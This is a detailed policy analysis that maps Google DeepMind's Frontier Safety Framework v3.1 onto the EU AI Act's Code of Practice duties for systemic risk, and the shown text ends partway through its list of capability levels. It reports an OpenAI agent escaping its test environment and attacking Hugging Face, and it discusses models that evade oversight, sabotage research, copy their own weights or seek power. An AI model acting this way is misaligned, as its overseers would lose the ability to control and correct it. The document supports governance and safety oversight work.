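# How Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels Map onto the EU Code of Practice's Systemic Risk Duties

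## The two documents and their legal force

Google's Frontier Safety Framework is a published protocol for managing severe risks from the company's most capable AI models, chiefly Google DeepMind's Gemini family. Google wrote the framework for itself and reserves the right to change it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission can use fines to enforce the legal duties that underlie it. Google has signed the Code, so a decision such as whether a new Gemini model is safe enough to release now falls under both documents.

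### Google's framework

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, covers four risk domains. Three concern misuse. The CBRN domain covers models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and the cyber domain covers models that help with attacks on computer systems. The harmful manipulation domain covers models persuasive enough to shift people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and Google calls its work there exploratory. The fourth domain, machine learning R&D and misalignment, covers models that could speed up or automate AI research and models that might undermine human control. Google leaves other kinds of risk to its AI Principles and general safety practices.

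The framework is based on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds safeguards. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so. A CCL describes a model without safeguards, so Google can still release a model that has reached one if it judges the safeguards good enough.

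A Tracked Capability Level (TCL) works in the same way for harm that Google calls "significant but not severe". Google has defined TCLs for CBRN and for machine learning R&D and misalignment, but not for cyber or manipulation. An alert threshold sits slightly below a CCL and gives early warning that a model may reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan.

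Google applies these levels in five steps. In the first, risk identification, it surveys the harms its models could cause, picks out those that could be significant or severe, and develops scenarios for them. In the second, inherent risk assessment, it measures the model's capabilities against the CCLs and TCLs without taking safeguards into account. It mainly uses "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around the specific threats in those scenarios. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may skip this for small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It runs a new full assessment of a later version only if the model's capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement.

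The third step is mitigation. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the learned numbers it runs on, against theft and tampering. Deployment mitigations, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and suspending accounts, counter harmful use or behaviour once the model is deployed. Google then assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place. If the model has reached a CCL, Google also produces a safety case, an assessable argument that the severe risk has been reduced to an acceptable level.

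The last step is the acceptance determination. If a model has reached no CCL or TCL, Google deems its risk acceptable without further argument, because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute much to the scenarios. If the model has reached a misuse level, Google can release it to outside users only after its responsible governance function finds the residual risk acceptable. Google must also judge the weights adequately protected.

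The framework has changed often since its first edition of 17 May 2024. AGORA's archive entry, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, lists that edition's domains as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D. Version 2.0, of 4 February 2025, began to address deceptive alignment, the risk that a model only appears to share its operators' aims. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* on 22 September 2025. It added a CCL for harmful manipulation and safety case reviews for some large internal deployments. Version 3.1 added the TCLs, merged misalignment into the R&D domain and raised the recommended security for the misuse CCLs.

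Version 3.1 appears to be the current edition. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, found that it was still the newest on 23 September 2026, and Google DeepMind lists no later one on its website. The October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon still uses CCLs and TCLs to assess that model.

### Article 55 and the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep their models secure. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to define in a statute, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy and presumes that a model belongs in this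 class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the presumption.

The proxy goes out of date quickly. The chairs of the drafting group wrote the Code on the assumption that 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 mark within a few years. They also named Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a model the duties cover, so Google is almost certainly in scope.

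It is less clear which Google models are in scope. Google defines a frontier model partly by comparison with its own range, as one whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", whereas the Act's presumption depends on an absolute amount of computation. A Gemini model that trails Google's best could therefore fall outside the framework's ordinary process and still carry duties under Article 55. The framework does allow Google to test such models to see whether they need a full assessment.

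Nobody has to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes it as a voluntary tool, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Google is on the Commission's list of signatories; Meta is not. A company that stays out owes the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that it meets them. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last, called the Code from here on, deals with systemic risk. Its signatories make ten commitments:

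1. **Framework:** adopt a state-of-the-art safety and security framework, follow it and keep it up to date.
2. **Identification:** find the model's systemic risks through a structured process and write scenarios for them.
3. **Analysis:** study each risk through evaluations, modelling, estimates and monitoring after release.
4. **Acceptance:** fix criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead only if the model meets them.
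5. **Safety mitigations:** build safeguards into the model and its deployment throughout its life.
6. **Security mitigations:** protect the model against theft and unauthorised access.
7. **Model Reports:** report the model's risks and mitigations to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers.
8. **Responsibility:** assign and resource the management of systemic risk within the company.
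9. **Serious incidents:** track, document and report them to the authorities within set deadlines.
10. **Documentation:** keep records, and publish summaries where these are needed to reduce systemic risk.

The first four commitments, together with the mitigations, form a cycle. A signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Google's five steps are similar, but they put mitigation before the acceptance decision. The two processes can end up similar in practice, because Google also describes repeatedly improving and testing its safeguards before release.

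Signing the Code gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act. But the Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can accept that a company follows the Code and still find that it has breached Article 55.

Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), while the public may get only a summary. Version 3.1 of Google's framework mentions neither the Act nor the Code. Google may have sent the AI Office that version or a fuller one, and the public record does not show which. A duty missing from version 3.1 is therefore a gap in what Google has published, but does not by itself prove a breach.

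### Placing on the market

Several of these duties are due when a provider places a model on the market. The Act defines this as first making the model available on the Union market, which means supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. Article 2, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends to providers established in third countries. Under recital 97, a company also places its own model on the market when it builds the model into its own product and offers that product in the Union, as Google would by offering an app there with a new Gemini model inside.

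By that date, a signatory must have completed the full cycle of risk assessment and mitigation and submitted its Model Report. It must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks earlier, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. Starting from that date, it must review the framework at least once every twelve months.

Google's own trigger, the first external deployment, is similar to placement on the Union market but not identical. For example, a release confined to the United States is an external deployment but places nothing on the Union market. The difference should rarely matter for a worldwide launch, but in a staged release the two events can fall on different dates.

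The Act is harder to apply before a model's release, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) treats this as a structural gap, because a model can do damage during internal testing. In summer 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

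The Code is clearer than the Act about unreleased models. Its signatories recognise that they should assess and mitigate systemic risk along the entire model lifecycle, including development before release. As a signatory, Google has therefore accepted this principle for its own unreleased models. It is still disputed whether the Commission could fine a company for neglecting it.

### What the AI Office can demand

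The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market on 2 August 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office now exercises the Commission's powers. It can request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. Access can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In a serious case, the Office can have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm WSGR. For a company of Google's size, the percentage is higher. A provider can be fined just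 for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office plans to start with technical compliance dialogues rather than fines and to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Formal requests still came quickly. The AI Office sent the first on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions on Article 55, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's commentary names Google as one of the recipients, but the Commission has not published a full list.

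The AI Office's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic are better documented. Bot Mutiny reports that it sent both companies requests about the summer's incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Code also covers all three. The episode suggests that the AI Office will not treat a company's voluntary disclosures, including Google's, as final.

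The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act just before enforcement began, entering into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, and banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, it did not roll back any rules already in force, including the duties on model providers. The Commission's powers over those providers began on schedule on 2 August 2026.

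The Omnibus widened the AI Office's remit in one respect that could affect Google. The AI Office already had sole supervision of most AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. That supervision now also covers cases where two companies in the same corporate group supply the model and the system. The Commission's page lists 10 July 2025 as the Code's publication date and mentions no revision, although the chairs had asked for a review about every two years.

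### Company thresholds and a legal process

Google's framework takes the opposite approach to the Code. Google begins with a short list of severe harms, works back to the capability levels a model would need to cause them, and concentrates on models that come near those levels. A model below every level is acceptable by definition. Google can also change the levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment by frontierrisk, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

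The Code first requires providers to identify systemic risks. Four are fixed for every signatory: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A provider must also look for any other systemic risk its model may pose, then analyse each one it finds and either accept or reduce it. The provider can use capability levels in this process, since the Code calls for measurable tiers of risk, but must justify them to a regulator. Even if a model stays below all of Google's CCLs and TCLs, which cover only the harms Google chose to list, the Code still requires Google to account for any systemic risk outside that list.

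## How to grade a match, and what earlier comparisons found

The Code and Google's framework are organized differently, so their sections do not correspond one to one. A single measure of the Code may also contain several duties, and Google may meet only some of them. A comparison therefore has to split each measure into the separate things a signatory must do. For each one, the checker looks in version 3.1 of Google's framework for text that commits Google to it, then in Google's model reports for evidence that the company did it for an actual model.

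METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework that helps with the splitting (METR, 2025). METR drafted it mainly from the Code's safety and security chapter, so its headings work as a rough checklist, though METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code.

Each requirement then gets one of four grades:

- **Stated:** the framework's text commits Google to the duty.
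- **Shown:** Google's published reports, or the framework itself if the duty concerns that document, show that Google did it.
- **Partial:** Google's text or reports cover only part of the duty.
- **Not shown:** the public record has no sign of it.

A requirement can be both stated and shown, or shown without being stated, for example when a model report describes a test that Google never committed to in its framework. Google could then drop the test for its next model without breaking its own rules. If Google meets only some of a measure's requirements, the measure gets "partial".

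### A worked example: the changelog

Under Measure 1.3 of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory that updates its framework must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. Google has a section called "Past Updates and Changes" near the end of version 3.1. The match looks like this:

| Requirement | What Google has published | Grade |
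|---|---|---|
| Version number | Numbers for all four versions since 2024 | Shown |
| Date of change | A date for each version | Shown |
| How the framework changed | Six entries for version 3.1 | Shown |
| Why it changed | A reason in one of the six entries | Partial |

None of these is "stated", because Google has included a changelog but has not promised to include one next time. The description of changes is also slightly incomplete. The frontierrisk review found that "Google DeepMind" had been changed to "Google" in the document, and the changelog has no entry for that. For versions 1.0 to 3.0, the changelog gives only dates.

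In the changelog, Google explains only why it raised the recommended security level, which was to protect against insiders and non-state attackers. In a blog post that it updated on 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that the new Tracked Capability Levels help it spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. The changelog gives no reason for merging misalignment into the R&D domain, and the frontierrisk reviewer presumed that the two risks have similar threat models and need similar mitigations.

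The changelog duty as a whole therefore gets "partial". Measure 1.3 also requires regular reviews of the framework, which need grades of their own.

### What the public record can prove

The AI Office gets the unredacted framework (Measure 1.4) and unredacted Model Reports (Measure 7.7). Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

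At least one other company makes this division explicit. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of its Safety & Security Framework under the Code. Google does not describe version 3.1 this way.

A grade of "not shown" therefore doesn't prove a breach, though some gaps are more informative than others. Google has good reason to keep the details of its defences private, but it could name the body that approves a release, or explain why it changed its framework, without helping an attacker. If it leaves out information of that kind, the AI Office has an obvious reason to ask for it.

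Grading a company only on its published framework can also give it credit for things it did not do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a short public report on a model), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

### Two errors to avoid

A grader can easily mistake similar wording for equal duties. For example, the Code uses the term "post-market monitoring" for monitoring a model after its release. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google listed what its monitoring should draw on, including misuse incidents, continued testing of safeguards and updated threat models. Stelling and colleagues found that in version 3.0, Google replaced this list with just the phrase "post-market monitoring". Someone searching for the Code's term would have found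 a closer match in version 3.0, even though Google had committed to less. Version 3.1 keeps the phrase and adds that monitoring includes information about incidents.

The other error is to read "may" or "where appropriate" as a commitment. Google writes in version 3.1 that "where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors, including governments". Google could engage nobody without contradicting that sentence, so the sentence does not qualify as "stated". "Aim to" is only slightly stronger. Google aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it does not commit to doing so. By contrast, the words "only after" in Google's release rule for models at a misuse level are a commitment.

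A fair comparison allows for the Code's own hedges. For instance, signatories must update their frameworks "as appropriate", so Google does not fall short by using similar words about when it will update its framework. The changelog duty has no such qualifier and applies to any update.

### SaferAI's scoring of version 3.0

Outside groups have graded Google's framework several times, using broader standards than the Code's. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI made the most detailed attempt. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with firm commitments scoring higher than hedged ones. The team read only the frameworks, not model reports, so it measured what companies had stated, not what they had demonstrated. Google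 moved from version 2.0 to version 3.0 during the work, and the team rescored the affected criteria.

Google scored 20 percent overall, which put it fifth. The median was 18 percent, and Anthropic came first with 34 percent. The four parts of the score carried equal weight:

| Part of the score | Google | Median | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
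| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 27% | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
| Risk governance | 12% | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |

Google was the only company to cover all four risk areas the team looked for: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and machine learning R&D. Its weak point was governance. Version 2.0 had named three internal councils, but version 3.0 referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

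The team found that version 3.0 had become weaker in other ways too. Google had written in version 2.0 that it "will" update safety cases, but changed this to "may". It dropped a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, from one of its R&D capability levels. It also began to take competitors' models into account when judging how much risk a release would add. The team could not tell whether Google had learned something or had simply relaxed its standards, because Google gave no changelog or rationale. Explaining why a framework changed, as Measure 1.3 requires, would help readers tell which it was.

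Version 3.1 keeps all of these changes. Google still does not name the governance function, but it now promises to submit any material update to a safety case to that function for review.

These percentages do not measure compliance with the Code, because Stelling and colleagues did not use any draft of it. They note that their criteria resemble some of its provisions and leave a proper mapping to future work. They also deliberately set a high standard. A company that matched the best score any company received on each criterion would still score only about half (the paper gives both 51 and 54 percent).

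Scores also depend on the evidence used. Meta scored one point higher than Google because its framework had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, a tracker that covers more than the frameworks, gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the policies of the same 12 companies, including version 3.0 of Google's, but does not score them.

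### Verdicts on version 3.1

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, does cover version 3.1. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including Google's answers to a questionnaire. It gave this evidence to seven outside experts, who each graded the areas they knew best and chose their own weights. The institute then averaged their letter grades.

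Google got a C overall and a C for its framework, behind Anthropic (B-) and OpenAI (C+). Reviewers gave Google credit for basing its security levels on those of RAND, a US research organisation. They criticised the lack of clear decision-making authority and of any internal or external audit. One reviewer judged that Google had in effect voided the pause commitments it made in earlier versions.

The grading sheets come close to a mapping, because they set passages from version 3.1 beside measures of the Code. But the Future of Life Institute offered the Code's text as background and told reviewers to apply their own judgement, so the C is not a compliance grade. In one pairing, the wording is similar but the duties are unequal. The Code calls for open-ended testing of a model to find unexpected behaviour, while Google promises to keep assessing whether there are other domains of significant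 or severe risk. Both concern unknown risks, but Google could keep its promise through general research, without open-ended testing of any particular model.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Google a D+ for its framework in July 2025, when version 2.0 was current. The institute raised the grade to C+ in December, after the release of version 3.0. The drop to C in 2026 is too small to mean much, since the panel had gained a member and had no fixed weights.

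The index and SaferAI's scoring are also not independent. The institute took its indicators for this area from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading. The institute says SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so the 20 percent for version 3.0 should not be applied to version 3.1.

The frontierrisk review is more favourable. The reviewer, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) writing in a personal capacity, calls version 3.1 a "meaningful improvement" and praises the earlier warning that TCLs provide, the stronger security standard and the clearer account of how Google manages risk. The reviewer finds the new governance section thin and would like firmer commitments on when Google will consult outsiders. The review gives no score. The two verdicts are compatible because the reviewer mainly asked whether version 3.1 improved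 on version 3.0, while the institute's panel graded version 3.1 on an absolute scale.

### One framework or two

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a second framework for their legal duties, in addition to their voluntary one. Anthropic, which already had its Responsible Scaling Policy, published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

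When a company has two documents, a checker has to pick the right one. The institute's grading sheets show that Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, and sabotage and loss of control, which matches the four risks the Code specifies. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets no capability threshold for cyber offence, so anyone who graded Anthropic on that policy alone would record a gap that the compliance framework fills.

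Google appears to have kept to a single framework. The frontierrisk reviewer tentatively welcomes this, having argued before that the other companies did not need two separate frameworks. A single document makes it less likely that a company will run its models by one set of rules and show regulators another. But Google does not indicate which passage is meant to meet which duty, so each match is the checker's own judgement. The record should therefore include the passage relied on and the reason for the grade.

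## Matching the lists of risks

Commitment 2 of the EU Code covers identifying systemic risks. If a signatory misses a risk at this stage, that risk gets no evaluation, acceptance criteria or safeguards of its own later.

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must automatically include the four specified risks on its list and find any others through an open search. Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios for every risk on the list.

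### How the open search works

The signatory starts its search by listing the risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the examples in Appendix 1, which include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. It must also consider what it knows about this model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office.

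It then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate. Appendix 1 lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, taken from the Act. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes companies that build products on the model. Six further, non-essential characteristics strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic. For example, a risk may grow with the number of users, develop faster than anyone can respond, or be hard to reverse.

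Sources are the features of a model or its surroundings that could create a risk. The appendix gives a non-exhaustive list of 37. Fourteen are capabilities, such as evading human oversight. Ten are propensities, or tendencies in how a model behaves, such as discriminatory bias. The other 13 concern the model's circumstances, such as its access to tools or how many people use it. After this analysis, the signatory decides which candidates are systemic risks.

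### The four specified risks

Google's four domains line up with the Code's four specified risks, but the definitions differ:

| Specified risk in the Code | Domain in version 3.1 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents | **CBRN:** helping to develop, prepare or carry out a CBRN threat | Google's capability levels deal with attackers, not accidents |
| **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | **Cyber:** helping to develop, prepare or carry out a cyber attack | Google's definition has no minimum scale |
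| **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | **Harmful manipulation:** misuse of highly manipulative models that could cause large-scale harm | Google looks at the resulting harm and calls its work exploratory |
| **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | **ML R&D and misalignment:** research capabilities or misaligned tendencies that reduce society's ability to manage AI risks | Google's domain also covers misuse and wider social effects |

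The clearest gap is CBRN accidents. Google treats CBRN as a misuse risk, caused by threat actors, although the word "threat" could include an accident. Suppose a well-meaning biologist follows flawed advice from a model and accidentally releases a pathogen from a laboratory. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests might prevent this, but verifying users and suspending accounts probably would not, because the biologist is a legitimate user. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a search for scenarios in which the model could give threat actors meaningful help, and the description does not mention accidents.

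Cyber offence is the closest match. To model the threat from Gemini 3 Pro, Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyber attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on critical national infrastructure. It divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and asked one or two experts to estimate what each phase had cost. It then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. This analysis addresses the Code's main concern, that a model could make serious attacks easier or more damaging.

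An attack that an AI agent starts by itself, like the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, is harder to match across the two lists. The Code's definition of cyber offence does not depend on who starts the attack. Google treats cyber as a form of misuse, so an attack that nobody asked for would fall under misalignment. This is acceptable if Google covers it there, but a checker needs to look under both misuse and misalignment.

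Google's approach to manipulation is narrower than the Code's. In its work on Gemini 3 Pro, Google distinguished process harms, where manipulation bypasses a person's rational judgement, from outcome harms, such as financial loss or damage to democracy. It focused on outcome harms in the high-risk areas that its own experts considered least remote. The Code's definition covers the earlier step of distorting people's beliefs or behaviour, and gives particular weight to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

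Google still calls its manipulation work exploratory in version 3.1 of the framework because the research is at an early stage and the CCL may change substantially. The framework's release rules for misuse nevertheless apply to manipulation. The exploratory label would not excuse a gap under the Code, because signatories recognise that precaution is particularly important where the scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

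### From misalignment to loss of control

Until April 2026, misalignment had a weaker status in Google's framework than manipulation does now. In version 3.0, Google called its misalignment section "illustrative only", left misalignment off its list of risk domains and set no acceptance criteria for it. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for stealth and situational awareness in November 2025, but under the framework no result would have blocked the release. The machine learning R&D levels did have acceptance criteria, and Google considered them the more mature way to manage misalignment risk.

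Version 3.1 now handles misalignment through the ordinary process. The first of the two old misalignment levels has become the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, with almost the same wording. A model reaches this level if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without safeguards, Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Google must then find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally for high-risk purposes, such as automating AI research. Google also promises to reassess the risk periodically.

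However, version 3.1 also dropped version 3.0's second, higher level, which covered models that could undermine human control even while someone monitored their outputs and written reasoning. The changelog does not mention the removal. The remaining level went from a CCL to a TCL, so Google now associates it with significant rather than severe harm. Google expects misalignment to become a severe risk at the higher R&D levels, where models substantially speed up or automate AI research. But a model might learn to evade monitoring before it becomes that good at research.

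Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses the Code's term, "Loss of Control", as its heading for this domain. That part contains assessments against the CCLs and the TCL, broader assessments of R&D and loss-of-control risks, and an alignment assessment. The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in version 3.1, so the new heading suggests that Google now treats its combined domain as the counterpart of the Code's specified risk.

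The heading does not change Google's commitments under the framework. The Code lists self-replication, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking among the ways people could lose control. Version 3.1 names none of these, although it notes that security measures also protect against a model trying to copy its own weights out of Google's systems. The TCL's reference to undermining human control is broad enough to cover the others.

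### Risks outside the four domains

The open search is harder to assess. Version 3.0 began with the domains Google had chosen. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes a step before this, in which Google considers "a wide range of risks" and analyses their characteristics to see which could be severe. Version 3.1 adopts this wording and names some of the inputs, such as internal risk taxonomies and external research. It also lowers the threshold from severe to "significant or severe" and leaves risks below it to Google's other practices.

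These steps resemble the Code's, but Google publishes only the result. Neither version 3.1 nor the account of risk identification in the Gemini 3 Pro report mentions the five types of risk or names a risk that Google considered and set aside. Readers therefore can't tell from either whether Google considered and set aside concentration of power or large-scale infringement of fundamental rights, both of which appear in Appendix 1.

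Google partly covers concentration of power. The Gemini 3 Pro report lists four main threats from AI that automates AI research, including that large disparities in this ability could concentrate economic power or destabilise relations between countries. Version 3.1 refers to "structural risks" in the same domain but does not define them. Coverage therefore depends on how someone gains power. A company that pulls ahead by automating AI research is in scope, but a government that uses AI to replace officials who might refuse unlawful orders fits none of the four domains well.

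Google's domains cover less of the risk to fundamental rights, though some of it falls under manipulation. For example, outside testers gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on topics such as radicalisation and harms to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. No domain covers discrimination or mass surveillance. If public authorities used a model to search a whole population's private messages, the risk would grow with the model's reach, and the search might require capabilities that only the most advanced models have.

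Google has a reasonable case for keeping to four domains. The Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can already make biased decisions or produce hateful content, so those risks may not qualify. Where the meaning of Appendix 1 is in doubt, signatories should interpret it partly by the probability and severity of harm, so Google can legitimately consider severity. The Code also requires scrutiny and documentation only in proportion to the risk. Its four specified risks are based on the same types, characteristics and sources that signatories must consider, so Google could run the full search and end up with the same four.

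But Measure 2.1 requires the signatory to list and analyse a risk before removing it from the list for these reasons. Google's bar also differs from the legal one. It depends on whether harm is significant or severe, and Google defines neither word. Under the Act, a risk can be systemic because of a model's reach. A model that slightly worsens millions of decisions about jobs or loans might never cause a single severe harm, yet still have a significant impact on the Union market. In version 3.0, Google promised to review whether the framework was appropriate for managing "systemic risk". Version 3.1 changes this to "significant and severe risk", which is further from the legal test.

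The Code's search for risks also concerns a particular model, whereas Google keeps a standing list of domains based on what it calls "early research" into future models. Google promises to keep looking for other domains. But version 3.1 mentions learning only from incidents related to the existing domains, so it is unclear how an incident of another kind would lead Google to add a new risk to the list.

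For risks outside the specified four, a signatory may use other acceptance criteria if measurable tiers are unsuitable. Google could therefore add discrimination to its list without defining a CCL for it.

Google may be right that its four domains are enough, but it has not published the reasoning that Measure 2.1 calls for. A list of the risks it considered, with a reason for keeping or dropping each one, would largely settle whether they are. Measure 7.3 requires signatories to describe their identification process in the Model Report, so the AI Office may already have this information.

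### Scenarios and grades

Measure 2.2 lets the number and detail of scenarios vary with what is appropriate for each risk. Google states in version 3.1 that it has developed specific scenarios for all four domains, but it does not publish them there. The Gemini 3 Pro report gives more detail for some domains than others. Google based its cyber work on real attacks. For CBRN, Google says it used published literature, case studies and expert surveys. It does not describe the scenarios, which is understandable because the details could help an attacker.

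The R&D threats are closer to broad themes, such as AI progress that outpaces institutions, and Google calls them abstract and uncertain. The misalignment threats are more specific. A model could sabotage code, research or decisions. The Gemini 4 Argon report has a section on threat models for each of the four risks.

Google calls this work "threat modelling". The Code treats that term as a common synonym for risk modelling, which is a later duty under Measure 3.3. Risk modelling means mapping the pathways by which a risk could materialise, and it must build on the scenarios. The same passage in a Google report can therefore be evidence for both duties.

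The grades are as follows:

| Requirement | Grade |
|---|---|
| 2.1: Identify CBRN attacks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control | Stated and shown |
| 2.1: Identify CBRN accidents | Not shown |
| 2.1: Search for other systemic risks across the five types | Partial |
| 2.2: Develop scenarios for the four specified risks, apart from CBRN accidents | Stated and shown |
| 2.2: Develop scenarios for CBRN accidents | Not shown |

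Both measures therefore get a "partial" rating. The only gap under Measure 2.2 is accident scenarios, unless a fuller search under Measure 2.1 identifies more risks that need their own scenarios.

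## Testing the capability levels as risk tiers

Once a signatory has listed its systemic risks, it has to fix the levels against which it will judge them. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Union's Code, these systemic risk tiers must meet three conditions:

1. The signatory defines them in terms of model capabilities. It may add other metrics, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of the risk.
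2. They are measurable.
3. They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

A signatory cannot use other criteria in place of tiers for the four specified risks, so Google needs tiers for all four. Its CCLs and TCLs are the obvious candidates. Alert thresholds are unsuitable because they only indicate that a model may be approaching a CCL, whereas frontierrisk describes TCLs as substantive capability thresholds in their own right.

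### The seven levels

Google defines five CCLs and two TCLs in version 3.1. Some definitions use "uplift" to mean the extra help a model gives someone who wants to do harm.

- **CBRN TCL:** The model gives actors with low to medium resources uplift in Google's reference scenarios. This creates a material risk of CBRN attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm.
- **CBRN CCL:** The model gives the same kind of actors uplift in reference scenarios, and the result is "additional expected harm at severe scale".
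- **Cyber CCL:** The model gives enough uplift with high-impact cyber attacks to produce additional expected harm at severe scale.
- **Harmful manipulation CCL (exploratory):** The model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts as they interact with it. Additional expected harm at severe scale would reasonably follow.
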